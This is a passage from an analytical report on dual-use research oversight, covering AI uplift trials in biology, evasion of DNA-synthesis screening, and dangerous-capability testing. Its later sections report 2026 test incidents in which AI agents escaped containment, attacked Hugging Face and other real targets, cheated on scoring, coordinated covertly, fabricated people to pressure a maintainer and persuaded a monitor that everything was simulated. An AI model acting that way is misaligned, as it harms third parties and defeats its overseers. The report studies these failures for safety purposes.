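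Nobody has ruled on the question. The convention has no inspectors or court, and a country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

Secrecy made the dispute worse. In July 2001, weeks before the disclosure, the United States had rejected a draft agreement on checking compliance with the convention. Other governments could not tell a defensive copy of a bomblet from an offensive one, and the United States would hardly have accepted the same defensive explanation from Russia.

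### How an uplift study works

Neither Livermore nor the Nevada project measured uplift, because neither had a comparison group. An uplift study randomly divides participants into two groups and gives only one group the tool or information being tested. If a share p₁ succeeds with the tool and a share p₀ without it, the uplift is often given as the ratio p₁/p₀. A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1 to 2 per cent or from 40 to 80 per cent, so the underlying rates matter too.

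Researchers have to choose participants who resemble the attackers they worry about, because a result from undergraduates may not apply to trained virologists. They also have to choose a baseline. Comparing people who use an AI system with people who have no help would exaggerate the system's effect, since any real attacker can search the internet. Finally, they need a task and a definition of success, preferably fixed in advance so that nobody can choose them later to suit the results.

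The task is almost always a harmless proxy, for legal as well as ethical reasons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that researchers who study how AI helps with weapons development, or who publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The legal risk is greatest in realistic uplift studies. The report's examples of safer proxies are making a pharmaceutical and growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the other relevant data is classified, especially data on how states use AI.

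The conventions bind governments, which must then prohibit the same acts by people under their control. Even government lawyers could disagree about whether the conventions allowed Clear Vision, so a university or start-up has good reason to avoid anything close to what they prohibit.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

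The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
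| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Researchers' assumption for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The difference on the core tasks was far too small to be statistically significant, and two more successes would have put the language-model group ahead. That group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, but when the researchers counted everyone they had enrolled, none of those differences was significant either.

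Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model that pooled the five tasks. It estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The estimate is for a single task and can't be multiplied across the steps of a project, because the steps aren't independent. Multiplying it across five necessary steps would imply that the whole project became more than five times as likely to succeed, but the same model gave a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

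The language-model group also got further through the tasks they didn't finish, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models were good at explaining routine procedures but often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

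Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that models supply knowledge much more readily than practical skill. Automated test results are consistent with this. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties before the laboratory trial began.

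Zhang also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. If so, uplift could grow as people learn to use the models, even if the models stop improving.

The participants in Cambridge had models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 arriving only in the last weeks of the trial. Far more capable models have appeared since, but no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published by early October 2026. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos, is not a substitute because it had too few participants for statistically significant results.

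### What a null result allows people to conclude

Newspapers and companies can easily report "no significant difference" as "no difference". Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded, their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose a reader initially thinks language models are equally likely to have no effect or to double the odds. She then learns only that the trial found no significant difference. If such a trial gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, she should still think there is about a 40 per cent chance that the models double the odds. If the alternative had been that they triple the odds, she should now give that about a 22 per cent chance. So the result is evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence against a modest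 one.

The pooled analysis supports a more useful conclusion, that an uplift of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task is unlikely. But this applies to these novices, using these models, over eight weeks, and extending it to a real attack requires further assumptions. The trial might overstate the risk because it left out acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project, all of which might defeat a novice however good the advice. It might also understate the risk, because participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, while a determined attacker could do both and take longer than eight weeks.

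Testing only novices also limits what the results can show. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps people with no training or makes experts more efficient. An expert can spot a wrong DNA sequence and ask a better question, so the models' mistakes might not hinder her much. Even if an experiment finds no uplift for novices, the models could still substantially help the smaller number of people who were already close to succeeding, and they may be the greater danger.

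Likewise, a positive result on a proxy task doesn't establish that anyone could carry out the real task. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with proxy tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, whereas earlier studies had found little or no effect.

### Testing the screening of synthetic DNA

Experiments can also test a defence. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to check orders for sequences linked to toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to investigate whether this software would recognise hazardous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that they generated more than 75,000 variants on computers, and that the software didn't consistently catch them.

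The team handled the weakness through coordinated disclosure, as is done with software flaws. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says that Jacob Beal, who develops screening software, asked whom they could safely tell. They decided that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to be told. The team worked confidentially with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months to develop a repair, and published the study in *Science* in October 2025, once the repair was in wide use.

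The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the repaired software caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. The variants were computer predictions and many might not have worked, so the 3 per cent it missed isn't the chance of a successful attack. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, report that updated software also performed well in a harder test. They cite laboratory work with harmless proteins that gives further reassurance, but they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

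Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that the officials and experts the team consulted disagreed about how much to publish. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could build on the work, while others wanted restraint. The team published the paper but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Researchers who want access have to state their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and IBBIS can release it more widely if the danger declines.

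This arrangement solves several problems that the botulinum case exposed. Other scientists can check the claim, the restrictions can end, and an organisation other than the authors decides who gets access. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running. The company knows of no earlier case in which a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access.

This approach has limits. The paper made public that the weakness had existed, and restricting the data doesn't restrict the design tools, many of which anyone can download. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access to the tools based on their risk, but Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3 per cent of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

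### When the experiment is itself a hazard

The more closely a proxy task resembles an attack, the more the experiment shows about the real danger, and the more it may help an attacker. The only fully convincing test of whether novices can make a weapon is to have them make one. The Nth Country Experiment came close by having its participants design a weapon on paper, which was possible only because a weapons laboratory ran it and already knew how to keep the design secret.

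The Cambridge trial was much safer. It taught participants techniques that students learn every year, and its virus was harmless. Publishing the results still carried some risk, because a description of where novices fail might help someone avoid the same mistakes. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed this risk and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, so industry had a say, though not a deciding one, in whether to publish a trial of its own products.

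A board like this would presumably have hesitated longer before releasing a large positive result. If boards withhold some positive results and release the null ones, the published trials will make the danger look smaller than it is.

The screening study was easier to justify than most because its researchers knew who could fix the weakness they found. Before running a realistic trial, researchers should ask what anyone would do differently after each possible result. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. If a company will add safeguards whatever the trial shows, it gains little from running a more dangerous version of the trial.

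One argument for these experiments is that safeguards also block legitimate scientists, and good evidence might show which safeguards are unnecessary. But some of that evidence doesn't require a realistic attack. The Los Alamos pilot was too small to measure uplift, but its researchers watched people work with an AI system on ordinary biology and identified several points where controls might limit misuse while still allowing beneficial work.

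## Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the accidents of 2026

Trials with human participants, like the one in Cambridge, are slow, and newer models soon surpass the ones tested. Testing an AI system by itself, on tasks that resemble part of an attack, is much quicker. Developers and government institutes do this to learn what a system could do if misused, before they decide who may use it and with what safeguards. During several of these tests in 2026, the systems attacked real companies and people.

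### How a capability test works

Testers first choose a threat, such as someone breaking into a company's network. They then build a proxy task. For network attacks, this is often a cyber range, a simulated network with a protected piece of data for the system to find. Next they try to draw out the system's best performance, which is called elicitation. They may give it more time or better tools, and they usually switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public version. Finally, they compare the result with a threshold at which the developer has to add safeguards or limit the release.

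The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its two cyber ranges in May 2026. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. This version outperformed the one Anthropic had launched a month earlier, so test results can go out of date quickly.

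Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a one in four chance of success on each attempt would still fail all ten about 6 per cent of the time, and the testers might conclude that it lacked the ability. Sometimes nobody thinks of the right test. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system that gave bomb-building instructions when users put the request in an unusual form. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release. The paper concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

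They also distinguish what a system can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). A model might be able to break into a hospital's network but never do so unless asked. The tests that went wrong in 2026 were measuring capabilities and accidentally revealed propensities.

### Protection or gain of function

The case for testing is that the danger exists whether or not anyone looks for it. A model trained to be good at programming also gains some skill at attacking software, and if the company doesn't test for that skill, criminals may be the first to find it. On this view, a capability test is more like studying a virus that already circulates in nature than like the H5N1 experiments. Test results also affect decisions about release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

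But elicitation can create dangerous capabilities as well as reveal them. Testers who remove a model's safeguards, give it tools and let it run for many hours have assembled a system more dangerous than any customer can use. Extra training for the test may give the model new skills. The testers' notes on how they got the best performance would also help an attacker with a similar model. Measuring a finished model is therefore closer to threat characterisation, while improving its ability to carry out attacks is closer to gain of function, and many tests do some of both.

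The closest parallel to gain-of-function research is training a model to have harmful traits in order to study them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such experiment. The company suspected that some of its training tasks rewarded cheating, and that this had contributed to its models' behaviour in that summer's incidents. It trained a model on 80 sets of real training tasks in which cheating had worked or could work. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies. It also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models did anything as bad in the cybersecurity simulations.

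I think this is one of the easier experiments of its type to defend. It answered the practical question of whether a developer should spend heavily on removing flawed training tasks, and a safer study would have answered it less well. OpenAI, for example, had found that cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to its own misbehaving model, but without a comparison it could say only that the increased cheating may have played a part in the misbehavior. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests put no real system at risk because another language model simulated the results of every action, and the company can delete the model it tested.

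The remaining risks are that someone steals the model or that a careless employee connects it to real tools. A virologist seeking federal money for a similar experiment would face outside review and might be refused, but no comparable American rule required Anthropic to get anyone's permission.

### Which methods testers can share

The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of competing AI companies. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", where rivals would benefit from sharing what they know. These include risk thresholds and the discovery that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, because other developers and governments could then prepare. Song and colleagues add that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system, rather than just testing it, could be sensitive to share.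 They also want testers to keep their materials secure, so that developers can't prepare a model for a particular test.

This is sensible, but the distinction between testing and eliciting is hard to apply. A test that doesn't elicit the model's best performance underestimates the danger, so the most informative tests will often use the most sensitive methods. A tester can publish the threat, the threshold, the number of attempts and the result while withholding the exact prompts and tools. Readers would then know what the tester claims but couldn't repeat the work. The Consensus doesn't suggest who should decide when a method is too sensitive to publish.

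### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cyber tests on several models, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. The main model was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The models worked as agents, which pursue a task over many steps without supervision. They got past the controls that should have isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

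According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and credentials for its messaging platform. They also entered an application that another cloud company hosted for a customer, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

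The agents were cheating on the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. The agents attacked outside companies to look for answers, but the break-in didn't improve their scores. Most of them already had the correct answer through an easier form of cheating and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it.

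OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI quotes some agents that refused, calling the activity unethical and leaving, and others that took part after noting that it was probably unauthorised.

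Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at those seven days. OpenAI itself says that agents had begun leaving each other messages in May and that the intrusion into its research cluster continued until 19 July. The independent evidence therefore covers the attack itself much better than how the behaviour developed or why nobody stopped it.

OpenAI's report is fairly frank on that last question. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In late May, one team had seen an agent using the message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know what this meant, so they fixed the immediate problem and the tests resumed.

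### The organisations that Anthropic's models breached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests that all came from one outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had left the internet connected by mistake.

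In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into several outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.

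In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which it had missed in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. A second search covered 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Rep. Casar's office had already complained in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months.

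Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. Its researchers then replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that Mythos 5 was reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company published the transcript so that others could examine it. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but it is also a reason to treat any developer's first account of an accident as provisional.

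The researchers also built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show how they would behave on the real internet, just as the ferret experiments didn't show what would happen in people.

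### AISI's 122 runs, and other tests

AISI had given its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. On 28 July, a security alarm revealed that some of the agents were using that access against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

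Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. For these reasons, 21 per cent isn't a sound estimate of Mythos 5's accident rate.

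Later work still suggests a real difference between models. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes findings that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. When Anthropic restarted the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. The models behaved very differently under the same test conditions, so it is hard to blame the conditions alone. AISI also found that Mythos 5 often carried on even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

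Models also acted on real systems in tests that the security company Irregular ran for Meta and Google. Kumari lists the Meta case, which involved Meta's Muse Spark model, among those that exposed weak test environments and access controls. However, METR (2026), which runs many such tests, said in late August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

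### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Both had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, and a few training environments still had to be reviewed by hand. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to turn off internet access by default, state in the instructions what is off limits, and use a monitor to end any run that breaks those limits.

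Before the real test begins, testers should also let the model try to escape from the test environment, offline and under close supervision. This is also a test of a dangerous capability, and perhaps the clearest case in which taking a risk deliberately is safer than waiting for an accident.

AISI first responded by requiring a positive reason for giving agents internet access. It later decided to run future evaluations without internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. This makes an accident less likely, but real attackers have the internet, so the tests may underestimate what a model could do for them.

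Anthropic now also confirms that every task has a solution, since impossible tasks seem to make agents look for workarounds. This is easy for a standard exercise but much harder for tasks at the limit of what any model or person has done, which are the ones that show how far a new model's abilities extend. OpenAI is trying a different remedy, training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task appears to be broken.

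OpenAI paused some training of models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and evaluation that involves tools. If an alert is of the most severe kind, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

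There are two reasons for caution about that claim. OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors, so it isn't surprising that they recognise it. And Anthropic found that one type of monitor it had recently built would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor too that everything was simulated. (Its monitors that block actions as they happen did catch this behaviour reliably.)

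In September OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Making the case before training makes sense because the model behind the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released, so a pre-release review would have missed it. But before training there is no model to test. The developer would have to argue from how earlier models behaved and how well it can contain the new one, and people drew wrong conclusions from both in 2026. The developer would also have a stake in the conclusion, as Fouchier did in his calculation.

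Outside scrutiny has increased somewhat. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October six METR staff have had access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents. Its long report on the company, published on 5 November, was a separate study of AI's role in Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

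### Restricting who can use the most capable models

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and critical infrastructure operators, which use it to find and fix flaws in their software. In June the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access. According to Kumari, the government had lifted the controls by 30 June. Anthropic then released Fable 5 more widely and restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of approved American organisations.

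This is managed access applied to a whole model. It has a firmer basis than OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, because Anthropic had evidence that the model could find and exploit real flaws. It also gives defenders a head start, as coordinated disclosure does for a single flaw.

Restricted release reduces the risk of misuse but does little to prevent accidents. OpenAI and AISI were running the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the open-source project, and any vetting scheme would have approved both organizations. Approved users may even get a more dangerous version of a model than the public does. OpenAI found that adding the software and standing instructions of its public product could reduce a model's tendency to compromise computer systems in its cyber test more than 100-fold. Mythos 5 also runs without cyber safeguards for its approved users, and Anthropic says it is preparing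 rules for them like the ones for testers.

### How the incidents compare with laboratory escapes

The 2026 accidents closely resemble laboratory accidents in some ways. The harm came from work meant to prevent harm, and ordinary failings, such as a wrong setting or a warning that never reached the right people, caused much of the damage. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, which no high-containment laboratory would do with a dangerous virus.

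The most important difference between an AI agent and a virus is that the agent may look for a way out. Given a hard task, it may try thousands of routes, and the next model will try better ones. A biologist can assume that the same virus will behave roughly the same way next year, but a good record with earlier models is weak evidence about the next one. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

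In other respects AI accidents are easier to deal with. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alarm, but nobody can contain an infection that quickly once the infected worker has gone home. Agents can leave accounts and code behind after a run, but people can find and remove them. Testers also have a written record of almost everything the agents did, which allowed Anthropic to reconstruct an attack seven months later. Investigators usually can't identify the cause of a laboratory infection.

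The records don't yield a usable accident rate. Anthropic's first search found six runs that attacked real systems among about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. AISI's figure was 10 in 122, about 1,900 times as high. The models, tasks and internet access differed between the two, and they will differ again in future tests.

Rules for containment and reporting are much weaker for AI tests than for biology. Biology laboratories have graded levels of containment, and those that handle the most tightly regulated pathogens must report releases and infections. The companies and institutes that run AI tests mostly set their own containment rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the law mostly defines these as incidents that involve death, injury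 or a link to catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count.

Most of what the public knows about these accidents therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and might not have found its own incidents without it. A legal duty to report near misses would make disclosure less dependent on companies' goodwill, but it would not have revealed the January incident sooner, because Anthropic didn't know it had anything to report.

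## How review and self-restraint work in practice

Anthropic couldn't report break-ins it hadn't noticed, and a review committee has much the same difficulty with projects that nobody sends it. The US health department's 2017 framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens relied on agencies such as NIH to refer proposals to a central group of reviewers. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the public record from the office that coordinated the reviews, lists four projects. (P3CO stands for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight".)

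| Referred | Project | Reviewers' verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could become airborne | Acceptable with changes | Funded |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread between mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funded |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen part not acceptable as proposed | Funded without that part |
| 2024 | Undisclosed, but mostly enhanced-pathogen work | Enhanced-pathogen part not acceptable as proposed | Not funded |

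All four had already passed NIH's review of scientific merit, and none went ahead as first proposed. For the two 2018 projects, the reviewers found no safer method that would answer the same question equally well, but they asked for changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. Their recommendations weren't binding, but GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of the framework, found that the terms of both grants matched them. The reviewers therefore seem to have influenced the projects they did see.

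Accounts of the 2019 proposal differ. GAO reports that the reviewers found it acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it only after a revision removed the enhanced pathogens. ASPR says the reviewers found the enhanced-pathogen part unacceptable as proposed. It is therefore unclear whether the reviewers or NIH were stricter in this case, one of only four.

### Projects that never reached the reviewers

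Funding agencies had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". The health department didn't define "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people would take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, but the NIH institute for infectious diseases had written its own guidance telling staff to include doubtful cases. That institute made every referral up to September 2022.

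Nobody knows how many projects the agencies should have referred. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the fifteen agents and toxins on the older dual-use list. But most work with a listed agent doesn't make the agent more dangerous, and the framework also covered viruses that weren't on the list, so these figures don't show what share of eligible projects the agencies referred.

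The 2014 funding pause offers a closer comparison. NIH identified 21 projects or awards whose experiments fell under it, including the two projects referred in 2018. The framework's test was narrower, requiring that the virus be likely both to spread widely and to cause serious disease. Some of the other 19 may not have met that test, while others may have ended or dropped the risky experiments. The counts alone can't show whether the agencies also overlooked some.

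A project can also become riskier after the decision not to refer it. NIH funded the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, to study coronaviruses in bats. NIH didn't refer the proposal because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people, and because it didn't expect the experiments to make them more dangerous. In its second-year progress report, the group said it had built chimeras, viruses that combine genetic material from different viruses. NIH then required work on them to stop if they grew faster than a set limit. This was a sensible precaution, but it came after the group had made the viruses and depended on the group's own report.

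In April 2021, the CDC learned of another risky plan, to enhance SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, only because someone at the institution volunteered the information. That November, the CDC began to regulate chimeras that combine SARS-CoV-2 with certain genes from the original SARS virus. Less than a year later, researchers at Boston University posted results from a chimera of two SARS-CoV-2 strains, which the new rule didn't cover. The CDC can extend its list of regulated experiments after each such case, but the next experiment may still fall outside it.

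Agencies may also misreport what they have approved. Axios (2024) describes a report by Republican staff of a House committee about a proposal to insert parts of a lethal strain of mpox into a more transmissible one. The staff accused NIH of telling Congress that no one had proposed or approved the work. The health department eventually admitted that the researchers had received approval. The accusation comes from one party's investigators, and approval doesn't show that anyone did the experiment. But if their account is right, Congress couldn't rely on NIH to disclose what it had approved.

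### What a low count can mean

Four referrals might mean that scientists rarely propose such work, perhaps because they expect a refusal. They might also mean that funding agencies often fail to recognise it. The count would be four whether the agencies spotted all of four eligible projects or one in ten of forty.

A record of no refusals is just as ambiguous. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that the agency had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks. That could be because its scientists propose only safe work, because managers settle concerns before a formal decision, or because the agency is too lenient.

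Neither the literature GAO reviewed nor seven of the eight experts it interviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research. The eighth thought the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". Most risky projects would end without an accident even if nobody reviewed them, so the absence of a known disaster doesn't show that review works.

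The best way to find out is to check projects that nobody flagged, as the random audits in the 2026 policy could do. Suppose an agency receives 250 statements that a project is not dangerous and audits a quarter of them. If ten are wrong, the audit has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one is wrong, the audit will miss it three times out of four. A series of clean audits could therefore rule out widespread misclassification, but not a single very dangerous project. The auditors would also have to be better than the applicants at recognising the danger.

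Publishing more figures would help too. The health department already sends the White House a summary of its dual-use projects and their safeguards, and GAO recommends that it share such information with the public where safe. Some officials agreed and suggested publishing how many proposals agencies review and how many they turn down because of risk. The department neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. By December 2025, it had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations to define "reasonably anticipated" and explain how reviewers reach their decisions.

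### Papers on AI agents that attack networks

Published papers are easier to study than grant proposals, because anyone can examine the ones that reviewers let through. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) examines 54 papers published since 2023 on AI agents that carry out penetration tests, which are attacks on a computer network to find its weaknesses. Of these papers, 35 came from an index of peer-reviewed work and the other 19 were preprints.

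| What the paper reports | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Measures to protect the experiment and its immediate target | 91% |
| Recognition that others could misuse the agent | 57% |
| Release of the code or the attack prompts | 50% |
| Any countermeasure against misuse, including generic security advice | 33% |
| A concrete countermeasure | 15% |

Of the 31 papers that recognised the potential for misuse, 48 per cent reported no countermeasure and 77 per cent reported no concrete one. Countermeasures counted as concrete if they involved disclosing a flaw to the people who could fix it, restricting access to the agent, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

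Most of the researchers took precautions against accidents but not against misuse. Those who recognised the potential for misuse were no more reluctant to publish. About 70 per cent of the papers that released code or prompts recognised this potential, compared with 44 per cent of the others.

Releasing an agent can be responsible, because other researchers need the code to check the results. Most of these agents also automate well-known attacks, for which ordinary security advice may be adequate. Failing to report safeguard bypasses is harder to defend. Nine papers described getting around a language model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. Security researchers routinely report software flaws to vendors, but these authors seem to have treated a bypass as a routine step in setting up the experiment.

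Happe and Cito could count only what the papers reported. Another 43 per cent of the papers didn't say whether the code was available, and some of those authors may have withheld it for safety. Under very generous assumptions, including that all of those authors withheld their code for safety, 70 per cent of the papers took some countermeasure. Happe did the main classification of the papers, two language models classified them separately, and Happe and Cito reviewed any disagreements. Both also work in this field, and one of the two papers they used to trace the preprints was their own.

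Peer review doesn't seem to have made the papers more careful. The preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as the peer-reviewed papers, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Rules for conferences and journals

Six leading security conferences had ethics rules for 2026, and all reserved the right to reject papers that failed to comply. Only USENIX Security required every paper to describe its mitigations or list the risks that remained. Two others gave authors only a sentence or two of guidance. Most of the 54 papers predate these rules, so they provide a baseline but don't show whether the rules work.

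Happe and Cito are sceptical, because authors can meet most of the requirements by describing possible harms without preventing any. They note that an earlier study of impact statements at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also found that a norm doesn't by itself lead authors to deal with the harms. They propose asking authors what they did to prevent misuse and which risks they chose to accept. A conference could check at least the answers about access to the code or reports to a vendor.

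The best-known journal cases in biology, such as the H5N1 and botulinum papers, show that journals sometimes act on security concerns. They are no substitute for an audit, because they do not show how often this happens.

### What researchers support, and what they do

Many researchers accept review in principle. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A majority thought that research institutions should review work for potential harms before publication. But supporting review by someone else is easier than delaying one's own paper, and the 54 papers on attack agents suggest that the gap between the two can be large.

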